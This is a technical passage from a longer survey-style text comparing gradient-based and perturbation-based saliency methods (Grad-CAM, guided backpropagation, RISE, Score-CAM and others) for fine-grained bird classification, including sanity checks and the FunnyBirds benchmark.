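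In another study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet on pictures that both networks had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. They favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network, by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. So people could recognise the better network even from guided backpropagation maps, which hardly depend on the class. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that guided maps reflect the convolutional layers.

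### The randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working back towards the input. In the other, they retrained networks on shuffled labels, which forces them to memorise the training images, and compared their maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method fails either test if its maps stay the same.

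The main example in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) is a photograph of a junco, a small North American songbird, and an Inception v3 network whose weights are randomised in 17 steps, starting from the top layers. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps showed no change even when the whole network was random. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird's shape remained visible after several steps, although the signs of the values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) explains that the shape remains because these methods multiply by the input, which carries the picture's structure into the map regardless of the weights.

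Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passes their randomization tests and the two guided methods fail, but one of their measurements separates the methods less clearly. The structural similarity index compares local patterns in two images. By this measure, after Inception v3's weights were randomized, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided methods' maps did. This may be because smooth blobs score high on the index.

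In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the results of these tests depend on the task. If a picture contains one centred object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and the similarity of their maps then doesn't indicate a flaw in the method. To test this, they built pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one picture determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on this task. After they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the pairs, its guided maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of an untrained network highlighted both pictures.

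This doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues. Fine-tuning changes the convolutional layers, which can learn to filter out the baboon, and the guided map changes with them. The experiment shows that guided backpropagation depends on training, but not that the map changes when the user selects another class for the same network.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects that noise does well on the tests. The structural similarity index includes a covariance term, which is zero on average for independent random maps, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get an excellent score. Randomising a layer may also change the network less than it seems. In a ResNet-34, skip connections around the randomised layer left the logits strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful map should stay partly the same.

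Binder and colleagues then covered the patches of each picture that a method rated most important with blurred copies and measured how far the class's probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Both results can be true because covering the bird lowers the score of almost any bird species, so a clean map of the whole bird can do well on this test without being class-sensitive.

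Passing the randomisation tests is little evidence that a method can distinguish similar species. For example, a method could average the classifier's weights for all the blue species and draw a single map for the whole group. Randomising the network would change this map completely, so the method would pass, but its maps for the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala would be identical. The tests replace everything the network has learned, whereas comparing two similar species changes only the small part of the weights in which they differ. Grad-CAM passed the tests but still gave the top two classes largely the same hot spots on ResNet-50.

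### Shared evidence in the pixels

On a network with a pooled linear head, the chain rule gives the gradient of a logit as a weighted sum over channels, and the weights split into the group average $u$ and the remainder $r_c$ as before:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x} = \sum_k u_k\,\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x} + \sum_k r_{c,k}\,\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x}.$$

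The gradients of the channel means $F_k$ depend on the photograph and the network but not on the class. The term with $u$ is therefore the same for every species in the group, as it was in the Grad-CAM map. Suppose changing a body pixel raises the mean of the blue-plumage channel by one unit, and changing a wing-bar pixel raises the means of both channels by one unit each. With weights of (5, 1) for species A and (5, −1) for species B, the pixel maps have a value of 5 on the body for both species, and 6 for A and 4 for B at the wing bar. The pixel maps have sharper edges than the coarse Grad-CAM maps but the same values.

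Starting the backward pass from $S_A - S_B$ removes the shared part and leaves 0 on the body and 2 at the wing bar. Subtracting the two gradient maps before taking absolute values gives the same result. This also works for gradient times input, SmoothGrad with the same noisy copies, and integrated gradients with the same baseline, because these methods only average gradients or multiply them by fixed numbers. The resulting map is still noisy because it is still a gradient.

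This repair doesn't work for guided backpropagation. In the example with two hidden units, $S_A - S_B$ has weights of 2 and −2. The backward pass blocks the −2 and leaves values of 20 on the body and 22 at the wing bar, so the map again highlights the whole bird.

Pixel maps of a logit also depend on any offset added to all the logits, even though it doesn't change the softmax probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) discusses this problem. Taking the gradient of the probability would avoid it and make the map contrastive, like weighted contrast. But *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that such gradients "did not yield good methods" in its experiments. Its method instead computes a map for every class and removes pixels that matter more for another class. This takes one backward pass per class,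 or 200 for the birds in CUB-200-2011.

Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for the other classes from the map for the target. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), which introduced the method, finds it more class-sensitive than ordinary LRP but reports that "the explanations for similar classes are similar". Weighted contrast has the same limitation when no other species stands out. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) constructs a case where penalties from the other classes cancel the relevance of a useful unit, so the map assigns relevance to the wrong input.

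### Pixel maps of birds

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, a recent paper that tests on the bird dataset CUB-200-2011, observes that attribution maps still often look alike whether the network was right or wrong. Its baselines include integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. In its figure of a misclassified albatross, the highlighted pixels show that there is a bird but not which features led to which species label. This is only an example, but it is consistent with the algebra.

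Newer versions of integrated gradients mostly change the path or the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests several of them on general photographs, flowers and pets. It subtracts each method's deletion score from its insertion score, which is measured by restoring the pixels with the highest attribution first. In one comparison on ResNet-18, the difference was 0.238 for gradient times input, 0.379 for standard integrated gradients and 0.546 for one of the variants (higher is better). The choice of path and baseline therefore matters, but these scores track the probability of one class, so they don't measure whether a map highlights the features that distinguish two similar flowers.

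Pixel gradients may be more useful for choosing image regions for a classifier to process again. Korsch, Bodesheim and Denzler (2019), in *Classification-Specific Parts for Improving Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, found that a classifier using whole photographs often confused the gulls in CUB-200-2011 with one another. They trained a linear classifier limited to a few of the network's 2,048 channels for each species. For a new photograph, they took the channels selected for the predicted species, computed the gradient of each channel's mean with respect to the pixels, and averaged the absolute values across channels. They grouped the pixels with the highest averages into boxes, ran the network on each box, and classified the bird again with the extra features. This improved accuracy over the baseline.

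The selection step removes many channels that are irrelevant to the species and that a plain gradient map would include. But it keeps channels that separate each species from all the others combined, so a channel for blue plumage could still remain.

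## Comparison with perturbation-based attribution

A gradient predicts how a class's score would respond to a tiny change in the picture. Perturbation methods make a large change, such as covering a wing, and run the network again to measure how much the score changes. Most need only the picture and the network's output, so they also work on a model whose weights are secret.

### Occlusion

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced, slides a plain patch across the photograph $x$ and runs the network once for each position. The map records the fall in the score:

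$$O_c(p) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus p}),$$

where $x_{\setminus p}$ is the photograph with the patch at position $p$. A positive value means that the covered area supported the class.

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as the reference for their masking test. They drew example maps with patches 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. In the masking test, on 2,510 PASCAL VOC images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

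Even Grad-CAM's correlation with the occlusion map, 0.254, is weak. Its square is 0.065, so one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. If the two sets of values are roughly jointly normal, Grad-CAM and the occlusion map put two randomly chosen places in a photograph in the same order about 59% of the time. The figure is 56% for guided backpropagation and 50% for guessing.

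Some of the disagreement between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps is probably due to the occlusion maps. They change with patch size, and their ranking of background regions is mostly noise because covering a patch there barely affects the score. Comparing occlusion maps made with two patch sizes would show how high a correlation to expect between the two methods.

### LIME and RISE

Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in two places. LIME and RISE instead hide many areas at once, in random combinations.

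LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, first divides the picture into superpixels, which are groups of adjoining pixels with similar colours. It makes copies of the picture with random superpixels blanked out, records the class's score for each copy, and fits a linear model to the scores:

$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j,$$

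where $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies that are closer to the original count more in the fit. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the importance of superpixel $j$. A wing bar gets its own value only if the division by colour happens to separate it from the rest of the wing. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, blame the superpixels for LIME's inferior maps, and add that a linear model may not represent a complex network faithfully.

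Their own method, randomized input sampling for explanation, multiplies the picture by $N$ random masks $M_i$ and averages the masks, weighted by the scores $f_c$ that the network gives the masked pictures:

$$R_c(p) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(p)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(p).$$

Here $M_i(p)$ is 1 if the mask keeps pixel $p$ and 0 if the mask hides it, and $\mathbb{E}[M(p)]$ is the average value of the masks at that pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that $R_c(p)$ is then the mean prediction over the masks that keep the pixel.

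Suppose a network gives a species a probability of 0.9 when the bird's body and wing bar are both visible, 0.6 for the body alone, 0.2 for the wing bar alone and 0 for neither. If each area is visible in half of the masks, independently of the other, RISE gives the body a score of (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75 and the wing bar (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. A patch of sky that the network ignores scores 0.425, the average over all four cases, rather than 0. A value in a RISE map is therefore informative only relative to the rest of the map.

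Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by drawing a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarging it with bilinear interpolation and shifting it by a random distance. They don't mask pixels individually because small scattered changes can move a network's score erratically and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. On an image 224 pixels wide, each mask cell is 32 pixels wide, as wide as a cell in Grad-CAM's grid on ResNet-50. The random shifts smooth the map, but they don't make it much better at isolating a 15-pixel beak.

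The map also contains sampling noise. If half of 8,000 masks keep a given pixel, and the probability varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error at that pixel is $0.2/\sqrt{4000}$, or about 0.003. A small marking with a weaker effect than that is hidden by the noise, and halving the error takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their maps are noisy, especially when the objects differ in size.

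### Optimised masks

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), Fong and Vedaldi set out to explain mainly what a network has learned to do, and not its internal mechanism. They replace the random masks with a search for the smallest change that destroys the prediction. In its simplest form, the search minimises

$$f_c\big(\Phi(x, m)\big) + \lambda \sum_p \big(1 - m(p)\big),$$

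where $\Phi(x,m)$ keeps the pixels for which the mask $m$ is 1 and blurs or blanks those for which it is 0. The first term rewards a low score, and the second penalises hiding a large area. A further term keeps the mask smooth. The search uses gradient descent on the mask, typically for a few hundred steps, so it needs gradients as well as the network's output.

An optimised mask can take any shape, so it can cover two separate wing bars together. But with this freedom, the search can also find an odd pattern that disrupts the network's prediction without removing the evidence. Using a smooth, coarse mask reduces this risk but loses detail.

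### Perturbing one channel at a time

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but get the weights from perturbations instead of gradients. Their maps therefore have the same coarse grid.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, enlarge each feature map to the size of the picture, rescale it to values between 0 and 1, and use it as a mask $H_k$. The channel's weight is

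$$\alpha_k^c = f_c(x \odot H_k) - f_c(x_b),$$

where $x_b$ is a baseline image, usually all zeros. Their algorithm then passes the weights of all the channels through a softmax. This makes every weight positive, even for a channel that counts against the class.

Wang and colleagues motivate Score-CAM with an example in which the channel with the highest Grad-CAM weight responded to an animal's head. When only that channel's area was left visible, the score rose less than it did for the other channels in the example. They call this false confidence. But the gradient measures the effect of a small change to the whole photograph, and a head that matters there may be hard to recognise on its own.

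Score-CAM can give a channel credit for evidence that belongs to another. Take the blue-bird example with 12 body cells on a 7 × 7 grid and weights of (5, 1) for species A and (5, −1) for species B. Suppose the network responds to each visible cell as it did before masking. The plumage mask leaves the whole bird visible and the wing-bar mask leaves one cell, which is also blue. Multiplied by 49, the logits of B are 59 and 4, so the wing-bar channel gets a positive weight for a species that it counts against. Without the softmax over channels, the two maps are:

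| Method | A: body, wing bar | B: body, wing bar |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, normalised | 0.83, 1 | 1, 0.80 |
| Score-CAM with logits, normalised | 0.91, 1 | 0.94, 1 |

The score-based version of Finer-CAM subtracts B's scores from A's when computing the weights. At full strength, this gives both channels a weight of 2. The map is then 2 on the body and 4 at the wing bar, so plumage that doesn't separate the species still has half the maximum value. This happens because the plumage mask leaves the wing bar visible, and the weight for the whole plumage channel therefore includes the wing bar's effect.

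Wang and colleagues prefer probabilities to logits for $f_c$. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the "cat" map covered both animals when they used logits but distinguished the cat from the dog when they used probabilities. This makes sense because a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. For two similar species, though, the whole-bird mask can still score highly because it includes the wing bar.

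Ablation-CAM (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) sets one feature map at a time to zero and weights each channel by the resulting fall in the logit, as a fraction of the original logit. This avoids vanishing gradients. Ablation-CAM did better than Grad-CAM on VGG-16. When Desai and Ramaswamy kept only the hottest 30% of each image's pixels, confidence fell by an average of 38.9% with Ablation-CAM and 43.4% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ did much worse, at 60.0%. Since every method kept the same number of pixels, this supports the suspicion that Grad-CAM++'s earlier success came from its wider maps.

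On ResNet-50, with 20% of the pixels kept, the falls were 31.0% for Ablation-CAM and 31.7% for Grad-CAM. Desai and Ramaswamy expected similar results because the network has no hidden fully connected layers. With a pooled linear head, removing channel $k$ lowers the logit by exactly $w_k^c F_k$, so Ablation-CAM's weight is Grad-CAM's weight times the channel's mean, up to a constant factor. Multiplying by the mean favours features that cover a large area. For species A, it raises the ratio of the plumage weight to the wing bar weight from 5:1 to 60:1, and the wing bar nearly disappears from the normalised map, which is 0.98 on the body and 1 at the wing bar.

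The results of Williamson and colleagues' overlap test are consistent with this derivation. Ablation-CAM failed the test on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large, with p-values that round to 1. On DenseNet-201, Ablation-CAM passed at the last convolutional layer but failed at the normalisation layer that feeds the classifier head.

### Cost and published scores

The table gives the settings that Petsiuk and colleagues used on ResNet-50, with their ImageNet scores (lower is better for deletion, higher for insertion). The number of passes for occlusion applies when the patch stays inside a 224-pixel image.

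| Method | Setting | Passes | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Last layer | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 64-pixel patch, steps of 8 | 441 forward | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 samples | 1,000 forward | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 masks | 8,000 forward | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG-16, each requiring a forward pass. Score-CAM takes one pass per channel, plus one to obtain the feature maps and one for the baseline. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. Ablation-CAM repeats only the layers after the feature maps. With a pooled linear head, it needs no extra passes, because removing channel $k$ lowers the logit by $w_k^c F_k$.

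On hardware that classifies 1,000 pictures a second, the forward passes for the 5,794 test images of CUB-200-2011 would take about six seconds for Grad-CAM, 3.3 hours for Score-CAM and 13 hours for RISE. However, the masks in occlusion, LIME, RISE and Score-CAM don't depend on the class, so a program that saves all 200 logits from each pass can draw the maps for every species, and for every pair of species, without running the network again. Optimised masks need a new search for each class or pair.

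RISE's extra computation brings a modest improvement. Its deletion and insertion scores are the best in the table, but both tests hide parts of the image and record the class's probability, which is also how RISE makes its maps. In the pointing game with ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, RISE scored 88.9%, slightly below the 90.6% for CAM, which needs a single pass. Occlusion did worse than Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion, although it directly measures the effect of hiding part of the image, perhaps because its patch was more than a quarter of the image's width.

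Wang and colleagues' tests on VGG-16 favoured Score-CAM. When they kept only the highlighted half of each of 2,000 pictures, confidence dropped by an average of 31.5% for Score-CAM, 47.0% for RISE, 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 63.5% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks. Score-CAM computes its weights with nearly the same operation as this test, which may have helped it. Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks mark the smallest region whose removal destroys a prediction, and that region may be too small to support one. Wang and colleagues also measured the share of heat inside the object's box, which was 63.7% for Score-CAM, 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE. RISE's figure is probably low because its maps have no natural zero and their background values are well above zero.

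Score-CAM loses its advantage over Grad-CAM on birds. Zhang and colleagues measured a relative drop of 0.151 for Score-CAM and 0.174 for Grad-CAM on Birds-525. Score-CAM's drop was also lower than Grad-CAM's on CUB-200-2011 and Stanford Cars. These results are for a vision transformer, so the two methods could rank differently on a convolutional network.

### Why small marks are hard to isolate

A patch larger than the beak can't isolate it. The 35-pixel patch covers 1,225 pixels, and a beak 15 pixels long and 15 pixels deep fills 18% of that. The rest is face, throat or sky, any of which may have lowered the score. Even if only the beak matters, every patch that touches it lowers the score, so the map shows a blob about 50 pixels wide.

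A smaller patch causes a different problem when a marking is repeated. Suppose the wing has two bars and the network adds 4 to the logit if it detects at least one. Covering either bar alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a value of 0. RISE does better because it uses random masks. If each bar is visible half the time, the average contribution is 3 over all masks and 4 over the masks that keep a particular bar, so RISE scores each bar 1 higher than the background. With six bars the difference shrinks to 0.06, because random masks rarely hide the other five together. An optimised mask could in principle cover them all. A row of aircraft windows would cause the same problem as the bars.

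The fill that replaces a removed region can also influence the classifier's prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. They found blurring less prone to this problem but of little use for removing small regions, because a good classifier can recover the missing detail from the surroundings. On a bird, a grey patch may resemble a grey wing marking, and blurring a streaked breast may make it look like the plain breast of another species. A generated fill would look more natural, but the generator might restore the wing bar that was meant to be removed.

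Finally, the fall in one logit mixes shared and distinguishing evidence, just as Grad-CAM does. Measuring the fall in $S_A - S_B$ instead removes the shared part but leaves the other three problems. The table shows this for the blue-bird example, with all changes multiplied by 49. In the two-bar case, the network detects a wing bar as long as either bar is visible. In the last row, the network responds to the grey patch as if it were a marking that adds 2 to species B.

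| What the patch covers | Fall in A | Fall in B | Fall in A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body cell | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The wing-bar cell | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| The wing bar and three other body cells | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| One of two wing bars | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| One body cell, with a misleading grey patch | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The difference is correctly 0 for a plain body cell and 2 for the wing bar. But a patch over four cells gives the same 2, so it doesn't show which cell mattered. Covering one of two bars gives 0, even though the bars separate the species. The misleading grey patch also gives the same number as a real wing bar.

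On a network with a pooled linear head, the reason is visible in the formula for the fall:

$$\Delta(S_A - S_B) = (w_A - w_B)^{\top}(F - F'),$$

where $F$ and $F'$ are the channel means before and after the patch. Subtracting the logits changes only the weights. The size of the patch, the markings left uncovered and the artefacts of the filling all affect $F'$, and subtracting the logits leaves them there.

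This comparison is still worth making, and it does not require access to the logits, because $\log(P_A/P_B) = S_A - S_B$. Someone who can only send photographs to a model and read its probabilities can therefore compute a contrastive occlusion map, as long as the model reports the probabilities of both species to enough digits.

The table below compares the main methods for similar species. "One logit" means that the usual version of the method explains a single class and includes evidence that class shares with others.

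| Method | Resolution | Class sensitivity | Cost | Access needed | Main failure on similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Last-layer grid (7 × 7 on ResNet-50) | Low; one logit | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Feature maps and gradients | Highlights the whole bird for both species |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM variants | Same grid | Higher, but depends on the reference class | Close to Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | Cell too large for a small mark |
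| Plain and integrated gradients | Single pixels | Low; one logit | 1 forward and 1 backward, or about 50 of each | Gradients | Noise and shared evidence |
| Guided backpropagation | Single pixels | Almost none | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients and ReLUs | Same sketch for any species |
| Occlusion | Size of the patch | Low; one logit | Hundreds of forward passes | Output only | Patch covers the mark and its surroundings |
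| LIME | Superpixels | Low; one logit | About 1,000 forward passes | Output only | Mark merges with the area around it |
| RISE | Mask cells of about 32 pixels | Low; one class's score | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes | Output only | Small effects vanish in sampling noise |
| Optimised masks | Size of the mask's cells | Low; one class's score | Typically hundreds of forward and backward passes | Gradients | Hides shared evidence or creates artefacts |
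| Score-CAM | Last-layer grid | Mixed; better with probabilities | 1 forward pass per channel | Feature maps | Credits one channel with another's evidence |
| Ablation-CAM | Last-layer grid | Low; one logit | 1 run of the later layers per channel | Feature maps, with the ability to change them | Favours features that cover a large area |

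## What tests with known parts and with people show

Researchers usually rank heatmap methods by box tests and deletion tests, both developed on photographs of clearly different objects. A heatmap can score well on both without helping anyone tell two species apart. Tests on birds with removable parts are more informative, as are studies of whether heatmaps help people judge predictions.

### Why the usual scores mislead

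Suppose a bird covers 12 cells of the grid, and only one contains the wing bar that separates it from a similar species. A heatmap that colours all 12 cells evenly produces a box that fits the bird exactly and gets a perfect score. A heatmap that colours only the wing bar produces a one-cell box with an overlap of 1/12, or 8%, and fails, although both maps pass the pointing game.

Annotated boxes also show where people expect the evidence to be. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that this can lead to confirmation bias, because a heatmap on the object looks right even if the network used something else.

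The deletion test has a different bias. In this invented example, the network assigns high probabilities to species A and B and divides the rest among all the other species.

| | Species A | Species B | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Blue plumage removed | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Wing bar removed | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Removing the plumage lowers A's probability by 0.30 and removing the wing bar lowers it by 0.15, so a heatmap of the plumage scores better on the deletion test. But A is still twice as likely as B without the plumage, while the two are tied without the wing bar. This bias depends on the other species, because removing the plumage would not change A's probability if A and B remained the only plausible answers. In a dataset of 200 species, another species usually becomes plausible when the plumage is removed.

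Results on real birds suggest that these tests miss the problem. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on the bird dataset CUB-200-2011 and on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 12.63 on the birds and 12.74 on ImageNet (lower is better), and its insertion score was 55.73 on the birds and 54.81 on ImageNet (higher is better). Grad-CAM also did slightly better on the birds with the other two convolutional networks. The classifiers for the two datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign in the scores that Grad-CAM has more trouble with similar classes.

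### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of computer-drawn birds whose parts can be removed. It has 50 invented species, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images. All the species have the same body, but each has a different combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints vary.

The program removes a beak by redrawing the scene without it, which leaves no grey patch or blurred hole. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training pictures. When the remaining parts fitted several species, all of those species counted as correct. Because the network was trained on birds without beaks, the fall in the logit when the beak is removed is a reasonable measure of the beak's importance.

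The heatmap's estimate of a part's importance is the total heat inside the part's outline, which is widened slightly to include the edges. The test then produces three scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

Completeness measures whether the heatmap marks the parts the network needs. A part counts as marked if it holds more than a certain share of the total heat. Hesse and colleagues check whether the marked parts are enough to identify the species, whether the prediction stays the same when only those parts remain, and whether it changes when they are removed. Half of the score depends on leaving unimportant parts and background objects unmarked, so a heatmap can't get a high score by marking everything.

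Correctness compares the order of the five parts by heat with their order by effect on the logit. If $\bar{\rho}$ is the average rank correlation over the test pictures, the score is

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar{\rho}}{2},$$

so a heatmap unrelated to the true importances scores 0.5.

Contrastivity tests class sensitivity. For each picture, Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share two parts with the bird, without any overlap. One might have the same beak and wings, and the other the same feet and tail. The heatmap for the first species should put more heat on the beak and wings than the heatmap for the second, and less on the feet and tail. Random maps would score about 0.5, while identical maps would score 0 because a tie counts as a failure.

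| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| VGG-16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
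| Vision transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM averages 0.86 over the three scores and integrated gradients averages 0.85. This difference means little, because the averages for integrated gradients and gradient times input moved by up to 0.039 when Hesse and colleagues trained the networks a second time. Grad-CAM falls well below integrated gradients on ResNet-50 (0.69 versus 0.81) and on the vision transformer (0.66 versus 0.82).

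Grad-CAM's correctness of 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.10. On that network, Grad-CAM (before the ReLU) divides the logit exactly among the cells of the last layer, apart from the bias. These cell contributions can still be a poor guide to what each body part contributed, because a cell can cover several parts at once and depends on pixels far outside it. The network's response to a missing beak may also depend on which other parts are visible.

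Hesse and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and RISE tend to be incomplete because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. All the general-purpose methods they tested did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. Every method was weak on correctness, including the pixel-level ones, so a finer grid alone would not solve the problem.

The transformer's contrastivity of 0.48 is no better than chance. Since identical maps would have scored 0, Grad-CAM's maps for the two species must usually have differed, but not in a way that matched the parts. This fits the earlier concern that a transformer's evidence may sit in the wrong patch. It also shows that a heatmap can change between classes without being class-sensitive in any useful sense.

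The high contrastivity on VGG-16 is little evidence of how Grad-CAM performs on sparrows, because the two species in each comparison match different parts of the bird. The evidence for them is therefore in different places, as it is for a cat and a dog in one photograph. A test of shared evidence would use two species that both match the bird's beak and wings, where only the first matches its feet and only the second matches its tail.

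FunnyBirds species are also less alike than they sound. The designs include 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, and Hesse and colleagues drew the 50 species at random from the 2,592 combinations. Two species therefore share on average

$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{6} \approx 1.1$$

of their five parts. ResNet-50 classified every test picture correctly. The dataset is good evidence about faithfulness and coarseness, but weaker evidence about classes that look nearly the same, and none of it comes from photographs. Hesse and colleagues did try real backgrounds and textured parts, and say that their results hardly changed.

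They also tested counterfactual visual explanations, which swap regions between pictures of two species until the prediction changes. A sensible swap exchanges matching parts, such as a beak for a beak. When the two birds differed in about four parts, VGG-16's explanations contained nearly three mismatched swaps per pair. When the birds had the same pose and differed in only one part, the average was still 1.65, so comparing two species directly does not guarantee comparisons that make sense to a person.

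### Later work with FunnyBirds

Elisha and colleagues repeated the three tests on the ResNet-50 that comes with FunnyBirds. Grad-CAM scored 0.70 for completeness, 0.56 for correctness and 0.68 for contrastivity, and Score-CAM scored 0.72, 0.57 and 0.85. Grad-CAM's contrastivity was 0.10 lower than in the original test. Differences in implementation, such as the choice of layer or the treatment of negative values, could explain this, so small differences between published scores deserve little weight.

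Their own method, ConEx, came first on all three, with 0.78, 0.64 and 0.92. It builds its heatmaps from named concepts such as "yellow beak", and for this test they used the dataset's five parts as the concepts. The test scores heatmaps by those same parts, so ConEx had an advantage over Grad-CAM, which receives no information about parts.

*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses the dataset to test whether an attribution also predicts the effects of two held-out kinds of intervention. This guards against methods that do well only because they resemble the test. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps the standard tests to compare versions of integrated gradients. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) revises the evaluation for networks that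 compare patches of a picture with learned examples.

### Distinguishing marks on real birds

Li and colleagues tested DiffCAM against the body-part annotations in CUB-200-2011. These annotations mark a part such as the wing with a point, so they don't identify which marking on the wing separates two species. In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) outlined the distinguishing marks themselves.

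The researchers used 60 photographs of each of five species: Bohemian and Cedar Waxwings, and White-throated, White-crowned and Song Sparrows. For each species they chose two to four marks from an identification guide by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, such as the white stripes on a Bohemian Waxwing's wing. They outlined these marks by hand wherever they were visible in the 300 photographs, and measured how well each method's heatmaps overlapped with the outlines.

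The test favours Grad-CAM because Kondapaneni and colleagues drew a map from every convolutional layer and, for each mark, counted only the map that fitted best, which someone without the outlines could not pick out. But for a 15-pixel beak, even a last-layer map that coloured exactly the right cell would have an overlap of only 0.22.

Even with this help, Grad-CAM scored lower on average than the method proposed in the paper, which summarises a network's evidence in ten maps. The best average came from 300 maps for each photograph, one for each of the 300 most relevant channels, but someone has to look at them all. For a few marks, such as the Song Sparrow's whitish moustache stripe, one of the CAM methods did better than the 300 maps, although the overlap was low for all of them.

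A low overlap may result from the network rather than the explanation method. None of the methods found the white feathers under the Cedar Waxwing's tail, and Kondapaneni and colleagues suspect that the network doesn't detect them. They also found one map that covered both the orange beak and the striped crown of the White-crowned Sparrow, which the guide lists as separate marks. A network may not divide a bird into the same parts as a field guide, and where they differ, a map that accurately shows the network's evidence would score lower.

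People's eye movements offer another comparison on real photographs. For *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (2021), Rong, Xu and colleagues recorded the gaze of 25 people with no special knowledge of birds. Each person first studied pictures of two similar species, such as a Barn Swallow and a Tree Swallow, for as long as they liked. They then saw a new photograph for three seconds and said which of the two species it showed. Five people viewed each of the 11,788 photographs in CUB-200-2011. Rong and colleagues turned each person's fixations into a heatmap, with more heat where the eyes rested longer.

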